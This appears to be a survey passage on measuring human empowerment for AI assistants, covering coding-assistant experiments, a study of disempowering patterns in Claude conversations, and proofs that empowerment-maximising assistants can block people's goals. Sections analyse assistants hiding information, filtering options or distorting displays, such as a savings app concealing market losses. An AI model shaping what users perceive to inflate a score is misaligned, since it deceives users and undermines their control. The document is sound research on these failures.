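In a text editor, the human and the assistant see the same text. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the 2024 method, applied effective empowerment to coding assistants built on large language models (LLMs). They wanted to fix a common problem in which a programmer accepts a long block of suggested code, then has to find and repair the part the assistant guessed wrong.

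The state is the text of the program so far. The assistant proposes some text, and the human accepts or rejects it and then types something. The outcome variable is the text the program will contain later. A human's empowerment at a given point is the information that the next token (a word or a fragment of one) they write gives about this later text.

Ellis and colleagues don't estimate this directly. The information can't be greater than the entropy of the next token, and they approximate this uncertainty with a single sample:

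uncertainty ≈ −log₂ (probability the language model gives to what the human actually wrote)

If the model could predict the text, the human gave up little influence by not writing it. The method takes existing programs, picks a random point in each and finds the longest continuation whose joint probability stays above a threshold. It then trains the assistant to write exactly that continuation and stop. For example, if the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.8, the first three have a joint probability of 0.92, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.37. The assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the human.

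The limit is helpful because low uncertainty guarantees low empowerment. The assistant therefore takes over text where the human had little influence to lose. High uncertainty does not guarantee high empowerment, because the human may be confused rather than making an important decision. A beginner who has no idea what to write next is hard to predict, so the assistant will stay quiet when the beginner most needs help.

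### Predictable to whom?

Ellis and colleagues use the untrained version of the assistant's own language model to judge what is predictable, without showing it the problem the programmer is trying to solve. The score therefore measures what the model can predict from the code alone, as a stand-in for what the programmer, who has read the problem, would find obvious.

The model's uncertainty about what comes next can be higher or lower than the programmer's. A programmer may always name a running sum `total`, while the model gives `total` and `result` a probability of 0.5 each. That is below the threshold, so the assistant stops and the programmer types a name that was never in doubt. Later, a loop needs either `<` or `<=`. If the model gives `<` a probability of 0.95, the assistant writes it, even though the problem statement makes `<=` correct and the mistake would break the program.

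The choice of name and the choice of comparison are both just text in the outcome variable. The state doesn't include what the program does when it runs, which programmers care about far more than the exact characters and often can't see until they run the code. So although both parties can read the whole record, it leaves out much of what the human is trying to control.

### Tests with simulated and real programmers

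Ellis and colleagues trained three small assistants on 4,138 programming problems, each with a solution written by Google's model Gemma 3, so the "human" text in the training data also came from a language model. They tested the assistants on 554 competition problems, with Gemma 3 as the programmer. The simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems with the assistant based on Llama 3.1, and 7.0% with the best alternative, an assistant trained to continue for a fixed 20 tokens. The other two assistants showed similar gains.

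With a larger Llama model as the simulated programmer, the gains were smaller. The success rate was 28.2% with the trained Llama assistant and 17.0% with the untrained version. For one of the other assistants, the rates were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference of about one standard error. The simulated programmer accepted short suggestions from untrained assistants more often than those from trained ones, but it solved fewer problems with the untrained assistants' suggestions.

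Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes without help, and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the trained Llama assistant, and the other was the untrained version, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. A pilot study had helped the researchers choose both assistants and a much looser threshold of one in 16.

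Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. The reported p-value of 0.015 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.03. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be due to chance.

| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
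| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less. It is harder to say whether they liked it because it left the important decisions to them, since the other assistant made 60% more suggestions, and its suggestions were nearly twice as long. An equally quiet assistant that stopped at arbitrary points would have been a fairer comparison. The questionnaire covered relevance, deletions and enjoyment, but not whether people felt more in control.

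### Judging conversations from the outside

A chat assistant's record is mostly the conversation, but much of what matters to the user happens elsewhere. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this limits even a very large study. Sharma works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the team analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

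They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition doesn't use the information-theoretic measure, so someone could have a large channel capacity and still be disempowered, for example if they act effectively on a false belief that an assistant encouraged.

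One language model screened the conversations, and a stronger model rated those that remained for severity. On a test set, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But because a transcript rarely reveals a user's values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as whether a user was handing over moral decisions to the assistant.

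Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software. The team found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't fit users' values in 0.018%. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since a user who regrets sending a message the assistant wrote may never come back to say so.

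Users' reactions are an unreliable substitute. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up ratings than average. A user can see everything the assistant wrote, like it, and still be worse off by their own standards. To find out whether this happened, a researcher would need evidence from outside the transcript, such as later interviews with users.

### The outcome variables side by side

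The table lists methods since 2016 that measure one party's influence so that another can help it or researchers can judge the effect on it. In the last column, "yes" means the method describes what the human perceives separately from what the software records. The designers wrote all of these descriptions by hand instead of learning them from people.

| Method | Outcome variable | Who perceives it | Human's perception modelled? |
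|---|---|---|---|
| Guckelsberger and colleagues, dungeon companion (2016) | Nearby characters, the player's own position, direction and health, and whether the game is won or lost | The player's character | Yes |
| Salge and Polani, human empowerment (2017) | The human's own position | The simulated human | Yes, but with position only |
| Van der Heiden and colleagues (2020) | Grid of neighbours and their speeds, centred on the person | Roughly the person, though it includes the area behind them | Partly |
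| Du and colleagues, grid world (2020) | Positions of the human and the blocks | The simulator | No |
| Du and colleagues, Lunar Lander (2020) | Final positions of the lander | The software, and the player on the screen | No |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021) | Complete state, or no outcome at all for immediate choice | The simulator | No |
| Reddy and colleagues (2022) | Next recorded state, with variables chosen for each task | The interface, and usually the user | No |
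| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) | Complete joint state a random number of steps later | Both parties, by assumption | No |
| Baddam and colleagues (2025) | Grids of neighbours and their speeds, joined across the crowd | Nobody exactly | Partly |
| Yang and colleagues (2025), definition | Complete joint state | The simulator | No |
| Yang and colleagues (2025), estimate | The agent's own square | The agent | No |
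| Ellis and colleagues (2025) | Later text of the program | Both parties, on the screen | No, a language model predicts what the human will write |
| *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) | The leader's heading | The leader, by assumption | Yes, but combined with what the leader seeks to control |

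## 2026: proofs that influence and goal attainment can separate

The published methods all scored a person's control over some outcome variable, regardless of whether the person would ever want those outcomes. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed worlds in which they proved that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment leaves them unable to attain any goal they might hold, even though the person sees everything the assistant sees. The proof compares empowerment with individual power, a measure of goal attainment that Jobst Heitzig, one of the three researchers, had proposed with Ram Potham in August.

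### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a goal family, the set of goals that a person might hold. Each goal is the set of world states that satisfy it. For example, "the kitchen light is on" is the set of all states in which the light is on, whatever else differs between them. The robot uses a model of what the person would do if they held each goal. It does not try to infer which goal they actually hold, because Heitzig and Potham doubt that anyone can reliably infer goals that keep changing.

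For each goal g, the capability C(g) is the probability that the person would attain the goal by trying, discounted for each step it takes. The robot calculates it backwards from the end of the interaction. C is 1 in a state where the goal holds, and 0 in a final state where it doesn't. In any other state, C is its average value over the possible next states, multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1. That average depends on how the modelled person would pursue g and on the robot's behaviour, which must be the same for every g because the robot doesn't know the goal.

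Individual power adds up the capabilities across the goal family and takes a logarithm:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Ignoring the discount, someone who is sure of attaining whichever of four goals they choose has 2 bits of individual power, which is also the empowerment of someone with four doors to four rooms. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and penalises unreliability. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham favour, someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit. If a coin toss decides between the goals whatever the person does, each capability is ½, their squares sum to ½, and individual power is −1 bit. For any number of equally likely outcomes, individual power under pure chance is then the negative of its value under complete control.

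The formula follows from seven conditions that Heitzig and Potham want such a measure to meet. One is that delaying every goal equally shouldn't change which of two situations gives more power, so each capability must be raised to an exponent. Another is that shifting some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should raise the total, so the exponent must exceed 1. The formula takes a logarithm because the bits from two unrelated activities should add up. The formula for capability has weaker support, because their conditions allow several forms and they say they picked the simplest.

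Individual power measures whether a goal would come about, regardless of whether the person causes it. Suppose the goals are a warm room, a lit lamp, a locked door and a full kettle, and a robot achieves all four unprompted. Every capability is 1 whatever the person does, so they have 2 bits of individual power but no influence over any of the goals. This can't happen when the goals are mutually exclusive, a condition that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues impose for their main theorem.

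### A person who makes mistakes

Empowerment never falls when a person gains another distinguishable option, but individual power can, because the robot's model of the person can include confusion. Heitzig and Potham consider someone who usually picks the right option from a menu but errs more as the menu grows. If one of k options serves the person's goal, the person picks it with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably they choose. Individual power is highest when the menu has (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1) options.

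For a person with β = 2 and an exponent of 2, that is about six options. They would choose correctly 60% of the time and have about 1.1 bits of individual power. With 100 options, they would choose correctly 7% of the time and their individual power would fall to about −1.1 bits, while their empowerment would rise from 2.6 bits to 6.6.

A similar calculation gives the robot a reason to check before it acts. If the person gives the wrong command one time in ten and the discount factor is 0.99, the capability for each of two goals is 0.89 when the robot obeys at once and 0.96 when it asks for one confirmation. With two confirmations, it is slightly lower than 0.96 because of the delay and the extra chances for error.

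The model can also include what the person believes about the robot. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the same work, Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe a robot that can do task A or task B and has two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and binds itself to the labels, a sensible person gets the task they want, which scores 1 bit. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled, the person can only guess, which scores −1 bit with an exponent of 2. Doing task A without waiting for a button press scores 0 bits. So the robot labels the buttons. An assistant that calculates empowerment from its own full knowledge of the wiring has no reason to do this. In the 2026 paper's more general result, a robot that can make binding promises to a single, perfectly rational person does at least as well by announcing its plan as by following the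 same plan unannounced.

However, the model of the person is partly designed to steer the robot. In the 2025 version, the person expects the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they made this assumption to give the robot a reason to commit itself, not because it is realistic. A score based on this assumption can be a good training signal without being a good estimate of what a real person could attain.

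Neither paper reports tests with people. The 2025 paper includes one simulation, in a small grid where a locked door blocked the human's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. Every open square counted as a possible goal, so the goals the human could attain were the same as the squares the human could reach. An assistant that counted reachable squares would have had the same reason to open the door.

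### What an observer could learn about the goal

Empowerment has no goals in it and individual power is made of them, so comparing the two takes a quantity in between. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use goal revelation, the amount that an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens:

Rev(s) = I(G; ξ | s)

G is the person's goal and ξ (xi) is the trajectory, the whole sequence of states. Before watching, the observer knows only that the goal is one of N equally likely candidates. If the person wants one of four rooms and always reaches it, the observer learns 2 bits about the goal, the maximum for four goals. The observer learns nothing if the person would behave the same way whatever their goal, and at most 1 bit if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour.

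The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

B(s) ≤ Rev(s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

On the right is empowerment, in its closed-loop form and with the whole trajectory as the outcome. I(A → ξ | s) is the directed information that the person's actual behaviour generates. B is a floor calculated from individual power. Each inequality has its own reason:

- Empowerment is at least as large as the directed information because it is the maximum over all ways of behaving, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.
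- The directed information is at least as large as revelation because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The difference between them is influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as random fidgeting.
- Revelation is at least as large as B because success gives the goal away. An observer can guess that the person wanted whichever goal the trajectory satisfied. If no trajectory satisfies two goals, this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result, then limits how uncertain the observer can remain.

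Written out, with e = 1 − 2^I(s) / N as the largest error rate the observer could have, the floor is

B(s) = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. B is zero if e is as high as it would be for a random guess.

In the example of the two doors, the faulty mechanism sends the person to the wrong room one time in ten. If the person wants each room half the time, empowerment, directed information and revelation are all 0.53 bits. The floor is also 0.53 bits when ζ = 1, a value Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow. Individual power is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits. Because it can exceed empowerment, the chain uses a floor derived from individual power instead of individual power itself. Heitzig and Potham had already proved that individual power is never smaller than empowerment when there is a single choice, the person is fully rational, every outcome is a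 goal and ζ = 1.

A robot that maximises individual power therefore maximises a lower bound on revelation, though not necessarily revelation itself. The bound holds for the person in the robot's model, and for the real person only as far as the model is accurate. There is no guarantee in the other direction, because empowerment can be high when revelation is zero, and revelation can be high when attainment is zero.

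### The toggle board

The first of these separations, Proposition 2 in the paper, uses a small world. A person stands in a hub with four rooms around it and a board of seven on-off switches. Their goal is to be in one particular room, and once they enter a room they stay there. At each of three steps they can ask for a room, flip a switch or wait. The robot chooses between a policy that keeps the rooms closed but lets the switches work and one that opens rooms on request but disables the switches.

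When the switches work, the person can produce eight different results at each step by flipping one of the seven switches or none. Asking for a room has the same effect as waiting. Three steps allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. When the rooms are open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which makes 13 trajectories.

| | Switches work, rooms closed | Rooms open, switches dead |
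|---|---|---|
| Possible trajectories | 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | about 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Probability of attaining each goal | 0 | 1 |

An assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the switches and shuts the person out of every room they might want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the person could use the switches to signal which room they want, but that would convey at most 2 bits, and the doors would stay closed.

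The error has no upper limit. For N goals, m switches and T steps, the board scores T log₂(m + 1) bits and the rooms score log₂(NT + 1). Each additional switch gives the person another possible action at every step without adding a goal. In the three-step version with four rooms, a board with only two switches outscores the rooms. With 63 switches instead of seven, the board scores 18 bits and the rooms still score 3.70. With seven switches and 30 steps, the scores are 90 bits and about 6.9.

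Part of the gap comes from details of the example, but the board would score higher than the rooms even without them. If only the final state counted as the outcome, the board would score 6 bits and the rooms about 2.3. If the person could leave a room again and move freely between all five places, the rooms would score about 7 bits, still below the board's 9.

The proof concerns maximised empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend its conclusion to the 2024 method that trains assistants without inferring rewards, but that method uses effective empowerment. A person who only asks for their room generates no information while the switches work and 2 bits when the rooms are open, so effective empowerment ranks the two policies correctly here. The ranking would be wrong if the person got frustrated and began flipping switches at random, which could generate up to 9 bits.

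### The right signal and the wrong result

Proposition 3 shows that revelation and attainment can separate. Suppose two buttons, labelled "kitchen" and "garden", each open the right door 90% of the time, and otherwise an alarm sounds and neither door opens. Watching the doors reveals the person's goal except when the alarm sounds, so revelation is 0.9 bits, while the floor is 0.53 bits.

Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that a person who wants the kitchen still presses "kitchen" but gets the garden. An observer who knows about the swap learns as much as before, so revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person never gets what they want, so the floor drops to zero.

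The general proof works for any number of goals. Each goal leads to a distribution of trajectories. Revelation depends only on the collection of these distributions, while attainment also depends on which goal leads to which distribution. If pursuing one goal never attains another by accident, then a rewiring that shuffles the distributions so that no goal keeps its own reduces every capability to zero without changing revelation. So no score that ignores this pairing, including revelation, can guarantee that people get what they want. The scrambled keyboard that Reddy and colleagues described is a one-step case. Measuring attainment detects the scrambling without their assumption about noisier commands, but it requires a goal family and a model of the person.

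In the proof, the person keeps acting as if the buttons were wired correctly. A real person who saw the garden door open would soon try the other button, much as people learned to use a reversed mouse. The result matters most when a person gets only one try or can't tell that anything went wrong.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a second floor on revelation that a company could calculate from logs of real use, even when goals overlap. It compares p, the share of interactions in which users got what they were pursuing, with q, the share of all the goals in the family that a typical interaction satisfies:

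Rev(s) ≥ p log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose there are four goals and each interaction satisfies exactly one of them, so q is 0.25. If users get what they want 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the floor is 0.64 bits. At 40% it is 0.08 bits, and at 25%, the rate expected by chance, it is zero. But if users never get what they want, it rises to 0.42 bits, because consistent failure is also informative. Anyone using the figure has to check that p is above q and know which goal each user was pursuing, which logs don't always record. The researchers recommend the figure for monitoring but warn against training on it, since rewarding a system for its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

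### How often the scores agree in random worlds

The toggle board and the swapped wires are deliberate worst cases. To test less contrived settings, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person chooses once among eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome is a possible goal, and the person always picks the action most likely to achieve their goal.

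The order of the chain held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation through the person's behaviour was 0.497 bits, and the guaranteed floor was 0.274 bits. Observers missed information mainly because outcomes were noisy, and partly because two goals required the same action in a third of the states.

Empowerment and revelation had the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor did in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, because two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. The state with the highest revelation ranked on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Agreement weakened as the number of actions and outcomes grew, with the average rank correlation between empowerment and revelation falling from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to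 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

The researchers warn that the setting favours agreement. Every outcome is a goal, so the person has nothing like the switches to control. Every outcome also fulfils the goal that matches it, so no wires are crossed. Adding such switches or crossed wires could push agreement to zero. A home or an office has many variables that no one cares about, so 57.8% is probably optimistic for a real assistant, but the simulation can't show by how much.

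### When everyone sees the state

In these results, the human, the robot and the observer all see the complete state, so the person at the toggle board sees every switch flip. Measuring empowerment at the person's senses would therefore give the same 9 bits as measuring it at the robot's record, and the assistant would make the same mistake. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have proved a mismatch between control and what a person cares about, but they have no theorem about a mismatch between what an assistant records and what a person perceives, such as the one caused by the hidden control in the flat.

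Replacing the state with the person's perceptions is not enough to extend the chain to that case. For the donor who never hears back from the charities, a bank that follows every instruction makes all four goals certain, so individual power and the floor are both 2 bits. But revelation measured at the donor's senses is zero, below the floor. The argument fails at the observer's guess, because someone who shares only the donor's view can't tell which charity received the money.

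Heitzig and Potham sketch a version of their measure for people who see only part of the world. It replaces the state with the person's memory of their observations, and calculates each capability from their beliefs given that memory. Goals are still facts about the world, so the donor still scores the full 2 bits. The person facing four unlabelled buttons, with one press and no idea of the layout, has a one in four chance at each door and scores −2 bits with an exponent of 2. Heitzig and Potham present these equations as one of several possible ways to handle partial observation, and prove no separation result for them.

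## Ways to choose the human's variables, and what each costs

To train an assistant on any of these measures, a designer has to decide which differences between outcomes count. Using everything the software records leaves that decision to whoever chose what it records.

### Why the full state is not neutral

Relabelling outcomes leaves empowerment unchanged, as the switch from metres to centimetres did, because anyone who knows one label can work out the other.

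The level of detail in which the software records a variable can change what the assistant does, even when the person and their surroundings stay the same. Suppose a flat has two locked doors and a jammed curtain on a rail 160 centimetres long, and an assistant has time to fix either the doors or the curtain. Two working doors give four arrangements, or 2 bits. If the software records the curtain only as open or shut, fixing it is worth 1 bit, and the assistant fixes the doors. If it records the curtain's position in steps of 10 centimetres, there are 16 positions, or 4 bits, and the assistant fixes the curtain. In steps of 1 centimetre, the curtain is worth 7.3 bits.

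A finer record never lowers the score, because the coarser record can be computed from it and the data-processing inequality applies. A finer record can raise the score whenever the person's actions affect the added detail.

With continuous variables, noise takes the place of the step size. Someone who could put a slider exactly anywhere would have infinite empowerment, so *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds noise to each agent's sensor, partly to keep empowerment finite. The amount of noise can change which option ranks higher. Suppose an assistant can offer a person one slider with a wide range or two with narrow ranges. If the variance the person can produce is 255 times the noise variance on the wide slider and 3 times on each narrow one, the wide slider gives 4 bits and the pair gives 2. If the noise's standard deviation is a tenth as large, the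 wide slider gives 7.3 bits and the pair gives 8.2.

Economists met the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, set three conditions for ranking menus of options:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
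- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that only one ranking meets all three, and it simply counts the options.

The standard objection concerns nearly identical options. By the first condition, a traveller who can only take a train is as free as one who can only take a blue car. By the third, they are still equally free after each also gets a red car, but the traveller with two cars has gained almost nothing. Grouping similar options and counting the groups avoids this result, but someone has to decide which options are similar. Amartya Sen objected that counting options also leaves out how good they are, so by that measure three awful options offer as much freedom as three excellent ones.

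Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the human can bring about. If the outcome variable records a vehicle's type but not its colour, two cars that differ only in colour count as one outcome. A designer who chooses an outcome variable therefore decides which options count as similar.

### The human's actual senses

In the original definition of empowerment, the body of whoever is acting determines which variables count. Salge and Polani connect this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an Umwelt, the world as an animal perceives it and acts on it. They suggest that evolution has already discarded animals' irrelevant sensors, citing research on cavefish whose eyes degenerated. Nervous systems use energy to handle information, which also favors having fewer sensors. Salge and Polani suggest that a robot's designer might likewise keep only the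 sensors associated with "capabilities worth preserving".

The evolutionary argument gives some reason to think that what people can sense has usually mattered, but much less reason to ignore what they can't sense. Nobody can smell carbon monoxide or feel a stranger logging in to their bank account, and online banking is too recent for evolution to have responded to it. The parsimony argument works only if someone knows which capabilities are worth preserving, and the designer hoped to avoid making that judgement.

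Human senses might at least determine how finely to divide each variable, because people can't notice arbitrarily small differences. Psychologists measure the smallest change a person can detect, and for many sensations it is a roughly constant percentage of the starting level. Suppose someone can just notice an 8% change in brightness. That gives about 60 noticeable steps, or 5.9 bits, between a dim 10 lux and a bright 1,000 lux. Counting the 1,024 settings a dimmer logs over the same range would instead give 10 bits.

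But a person's threshold depends on the test. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviews experiments in which people had to identify a single stimulus with nothing to compare it with. Listeners could reliably identify only about six pitches, or roughly 2.5 bits, although they could tell far more apart when they heard them in succession. If brightness works similarly, the same dimmer is worth almost 6 bits to someone who watches it change and perhaps 2 or 3 to someone who walks into the room afterwards. A designer would have to decide which situation matters.

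Thresholds also count differences that people notice but don't care about. They remove the control whose 16 settings nobody can perceive, but most people can see a curtain move by a centimetre or two, so a score based on thresholds would still be higher for the curtain than for the doors.

### A model of perception learned from behaviour

Salge and Polani left open where a robot would get its model of a person's senses. One possibility is to learn it. Reddy, Levine and Dragan, in *Assisted Perception* (2020), built an assistant that estimates how a user's beliefs respond to what the user sees, then changes what it displays so that those beliefs become accurate. It doesn't calculate empowerment, but it shows what learning someone's perception requires:

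1. The assistant takes the true observation and estimates the state of the world.
2. Using its model of the user, it predicts what the user would believe after seeing each image or message it could show.
3. It shows the one that brings the predicted belief closest to its own estimate.
4. After each attempt, the user reports what they were trying to do. The software works out how a near-optimal player would pursue that task and searches for the model of perception that makes the user's actions look most sensible.

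A pilot who always corrects a tilt too late behaves like a skilled pilot who believes the craft is more upright than it is.

Twelve people each performed four tasks. In two of them, the researchers imposed a known limitation, so the assistant didn't have to learn a model. In the first, people had to recognise a handwritten digit from one row of pixels at a time, and the assistant chose which row to show next. They were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 71.7% when the rows came in random order, a small but statistically significant difference. Both methods did better than showing the rows from top to bottom. The second was a driving game with delayed video, in which the assistant predicted the current view and showed that instead.

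In the other two tasks, the assistant had to learn how the user perceives the display. In a navigation task with limited vision, it learned to point out nearby landmarks. In Lunar Lander, it learned to exaggerate the tilt indicator, and people flew better, possibly because they tend to underestimate tilt. Reddy and colleagues report substantial improvements over an unassisted display in every task.

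The Lunar Lander result also shows a limit of measuring empowerment at a display. Exaggerating the displayed tilt made people better pilots, but if each true tilt still has its own reading, the exaggeration only relabels the readings and leaves capacity at the display unchanged. A score that used the person's estimated beliefs as the outcome might reflect the improvement.

The method relies on the strong assumptions that users act almost optimally given their beliefs and that only those beliefs are wrong. A pilot with slow fingers would therefore appear to have poor perception. The designer also chooses the range of possible perceptual errors and the state that the user's beliefs should match.

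Behaviour also reveals only the perceptions that affect a task. A user with excellent colour vision who never needs it leaves no evidence of it. This could filter out trivial distinctions, but the training tasks would then determine which distinctions count. Empowerment measured with such a model would therefore depend on goals, even though Reddy and colleagues' assistant doesn't need to know the task once its model is trained.

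### Do people value perceptions or the world?

Even a perfect model of someone's beliefs describes only what is in their head, and most of what they want is outside it. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values depend on variables in people's own models of the world. For example, a parent wants their child to be safe at school, not just reassuring messages. To serve the parent, an assistant has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to the parent's idea of safety.

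This counts against using the record or the senses as outcome variables. A record of positions and temperatures has no entry for "safe", and the parent at work can't see whether things are safe. The assistant and the parent may also divide the world so differently that nothing in the assistant's model quite matches the parent's variable. Some people's variables correspond to nothing in the world, as when someone wants a house free of ghosts.

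There is still a good case for control that people can perceive, because perception lets them correct mistakes. Suppose a person tells a courier which of four addresses should receive a parcel, and the courier takes it to one of the other three 30% of the time. The person's choice carries 0.64 bits of information about where the parcel ends up. If an accurate tracking page lets them spot an error and ask for one redelivery, with the same 30% risk of a wrong address, the overall chance of a wrong address falls to 9% and the information rises to 1.42 bits. They also learn that the courier is unreliable, which someone without the tracking page might never discover.

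In this example perception increases control over the world, and the tracking page doesn't have to be the outcome. A designer can therefore accept Wentworth's point when choosing the channel's outcome, using the parcel's location, and still let the person's actions depend only on what they see. Someone still has to specify that the parcel's location is what matters.

### When the assistant shapes what the human sees

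Measuring the outcome at the person's senses also lets the assistant raise its score by changing what reaches them. Suppose a savings app shows a balance that moves with the person's deposits and with the market, and the market causes three times as much variance as the deposits. The balance carries 0.21 bits about the deposits. If the app hides the market's effect and shows only the deposits, with a rounding error that has one-fifteenth of their variance, the display carries 2 bits. The person perceives their own influence much more clearly but no longer sees whether their savings are shrinking.

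An assistant can have reason to hide things even when its goals match the person's exactly. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied games in which a human and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on, and each sees only part of the world. In their definition, an assistant interferes with observations if its action gives the human a less informative signal than another action with the same effects on the world and the immediate reward. One signal is less informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce it from the other by discarding or scrambling parts, but couldn't do the reverse. So a tilt indicator that exaggerates every reading doesn't interfere if the true readings can be recovered.

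In Emmons and colleagues' simplest example, the assistant does best by letting the human see whether its work succeeded. It installs CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine that doesn't log errors, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't, or do nothing for 0 points. Without a log, the human does best by doing nothing. If the assistant turns on logging first, the human runs the experiment only after a success and gains 0.5 points on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant knows nothing the human doesn't, the two can get the best possible result without any interference.

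This changes when the assistant knows something the human doesn't. Suppose the human asks for a list of CUDA versions, and only two of the five work with the other software on the machine. If the assistant knows which two and can't send a message, it does best to hide the other three. On its own, hiding them removes information. But if the human knows that the assistant hides only incompatible versions, they can learn something from the short list that they couldn't learn from the full one.

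Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for the assistant's whole policy, and prove that there is always a best pair of policies without it. The classic result that free information never hurts a single decision-maker thus extends to cooperation. They also prove that interference by single actions becomes unnecessary if the assistant can send unlimited free messages. They doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

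An assistant can also interfere to find out what the human wants. In another example, the human chooses between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as if it were built for graphics work, to learn which type the human prefers before it chooses computers on their behalf. This is interference even at the level of the whole policy. It is necessary only if the human picks the computer they like best without using the choice as a signal, and it is unnecessary if both sides can send messages freely.

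Human error gives the assistant a reason to interfere with the human's observations even when nobody has private knowledge. Suppose one of two command options is worth nothing and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7 points. A long manual page gives the exact values, and a short summary shows only which option is better. Emmons and colleagues model a human who makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. At the error rate in their example, the human picks the better option 98% of the time after reading the summary and averages 3.93 points. After reading the manual page, the human is right 73% of the time when the difference is small and almost always when it is large, and averages 3.86 points. The summary is slightly better, and it counts as interference.

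Their simulation used a game of choosing products in which the assistant could hide some of the options. The assistant had a stronger incentive to hide products when it had more information that the human lacked.

Interference in these games is benign because the assistant gains only when the human does. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though with more uncertainty. Real users rarely know an assistant's policy, and an assistant that maximises perceivable control doesn't share their reward. In the CUDA example, if the human perceives which version is installed, the full list gives them 2.3 bits of perceivable control and the filtered list gives them 1 bit. The assistant would therefore show all five versions, including the three that don't work. In the savings app, an assistant with the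 same objective would hide the market.

### A goal family

Defining goals by states of the world removes the incentive to manipulate displays, since changing what a screen shows doesn't change whether a door is locked. But the assistant must then make some assumptions about goals. Heitzig and Potham hope to keep those assumptions light by deriving the family of goals from large language models' general knowledge of human goals, so that nobody has to predict what a particular person wants.

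One rule requires that every state of the world belong to at least one goal. This leaves the level of detail open, because a single goal containing every state satisfies the rule, and so does a separate goal for each state. Suppose an assistant can either stock the kitchen or repair the front-door lock. If the goals are "dinner" and "a locked door", either choice makes one goal certain, which scores 0 bits of individual power. If the designer replaces "dinner" with eight goals, one per dish, stocking the kitchen scores 3 bits and repairing the lock still scores 0.

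Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a family may divide some goals more finely than others, and offer an alternative that makes every state a goal. The designer then no longer chooses the goals, and the calculation is faster, but the result again depends on how finely the record divides states. In a one-step version of the flat with the hidden control, and with no discount, their formula gives log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, for four door arrangements and log₂ 17, or 4.1 bits, for 16 hidden settings, so the assistant would again lock the person in.

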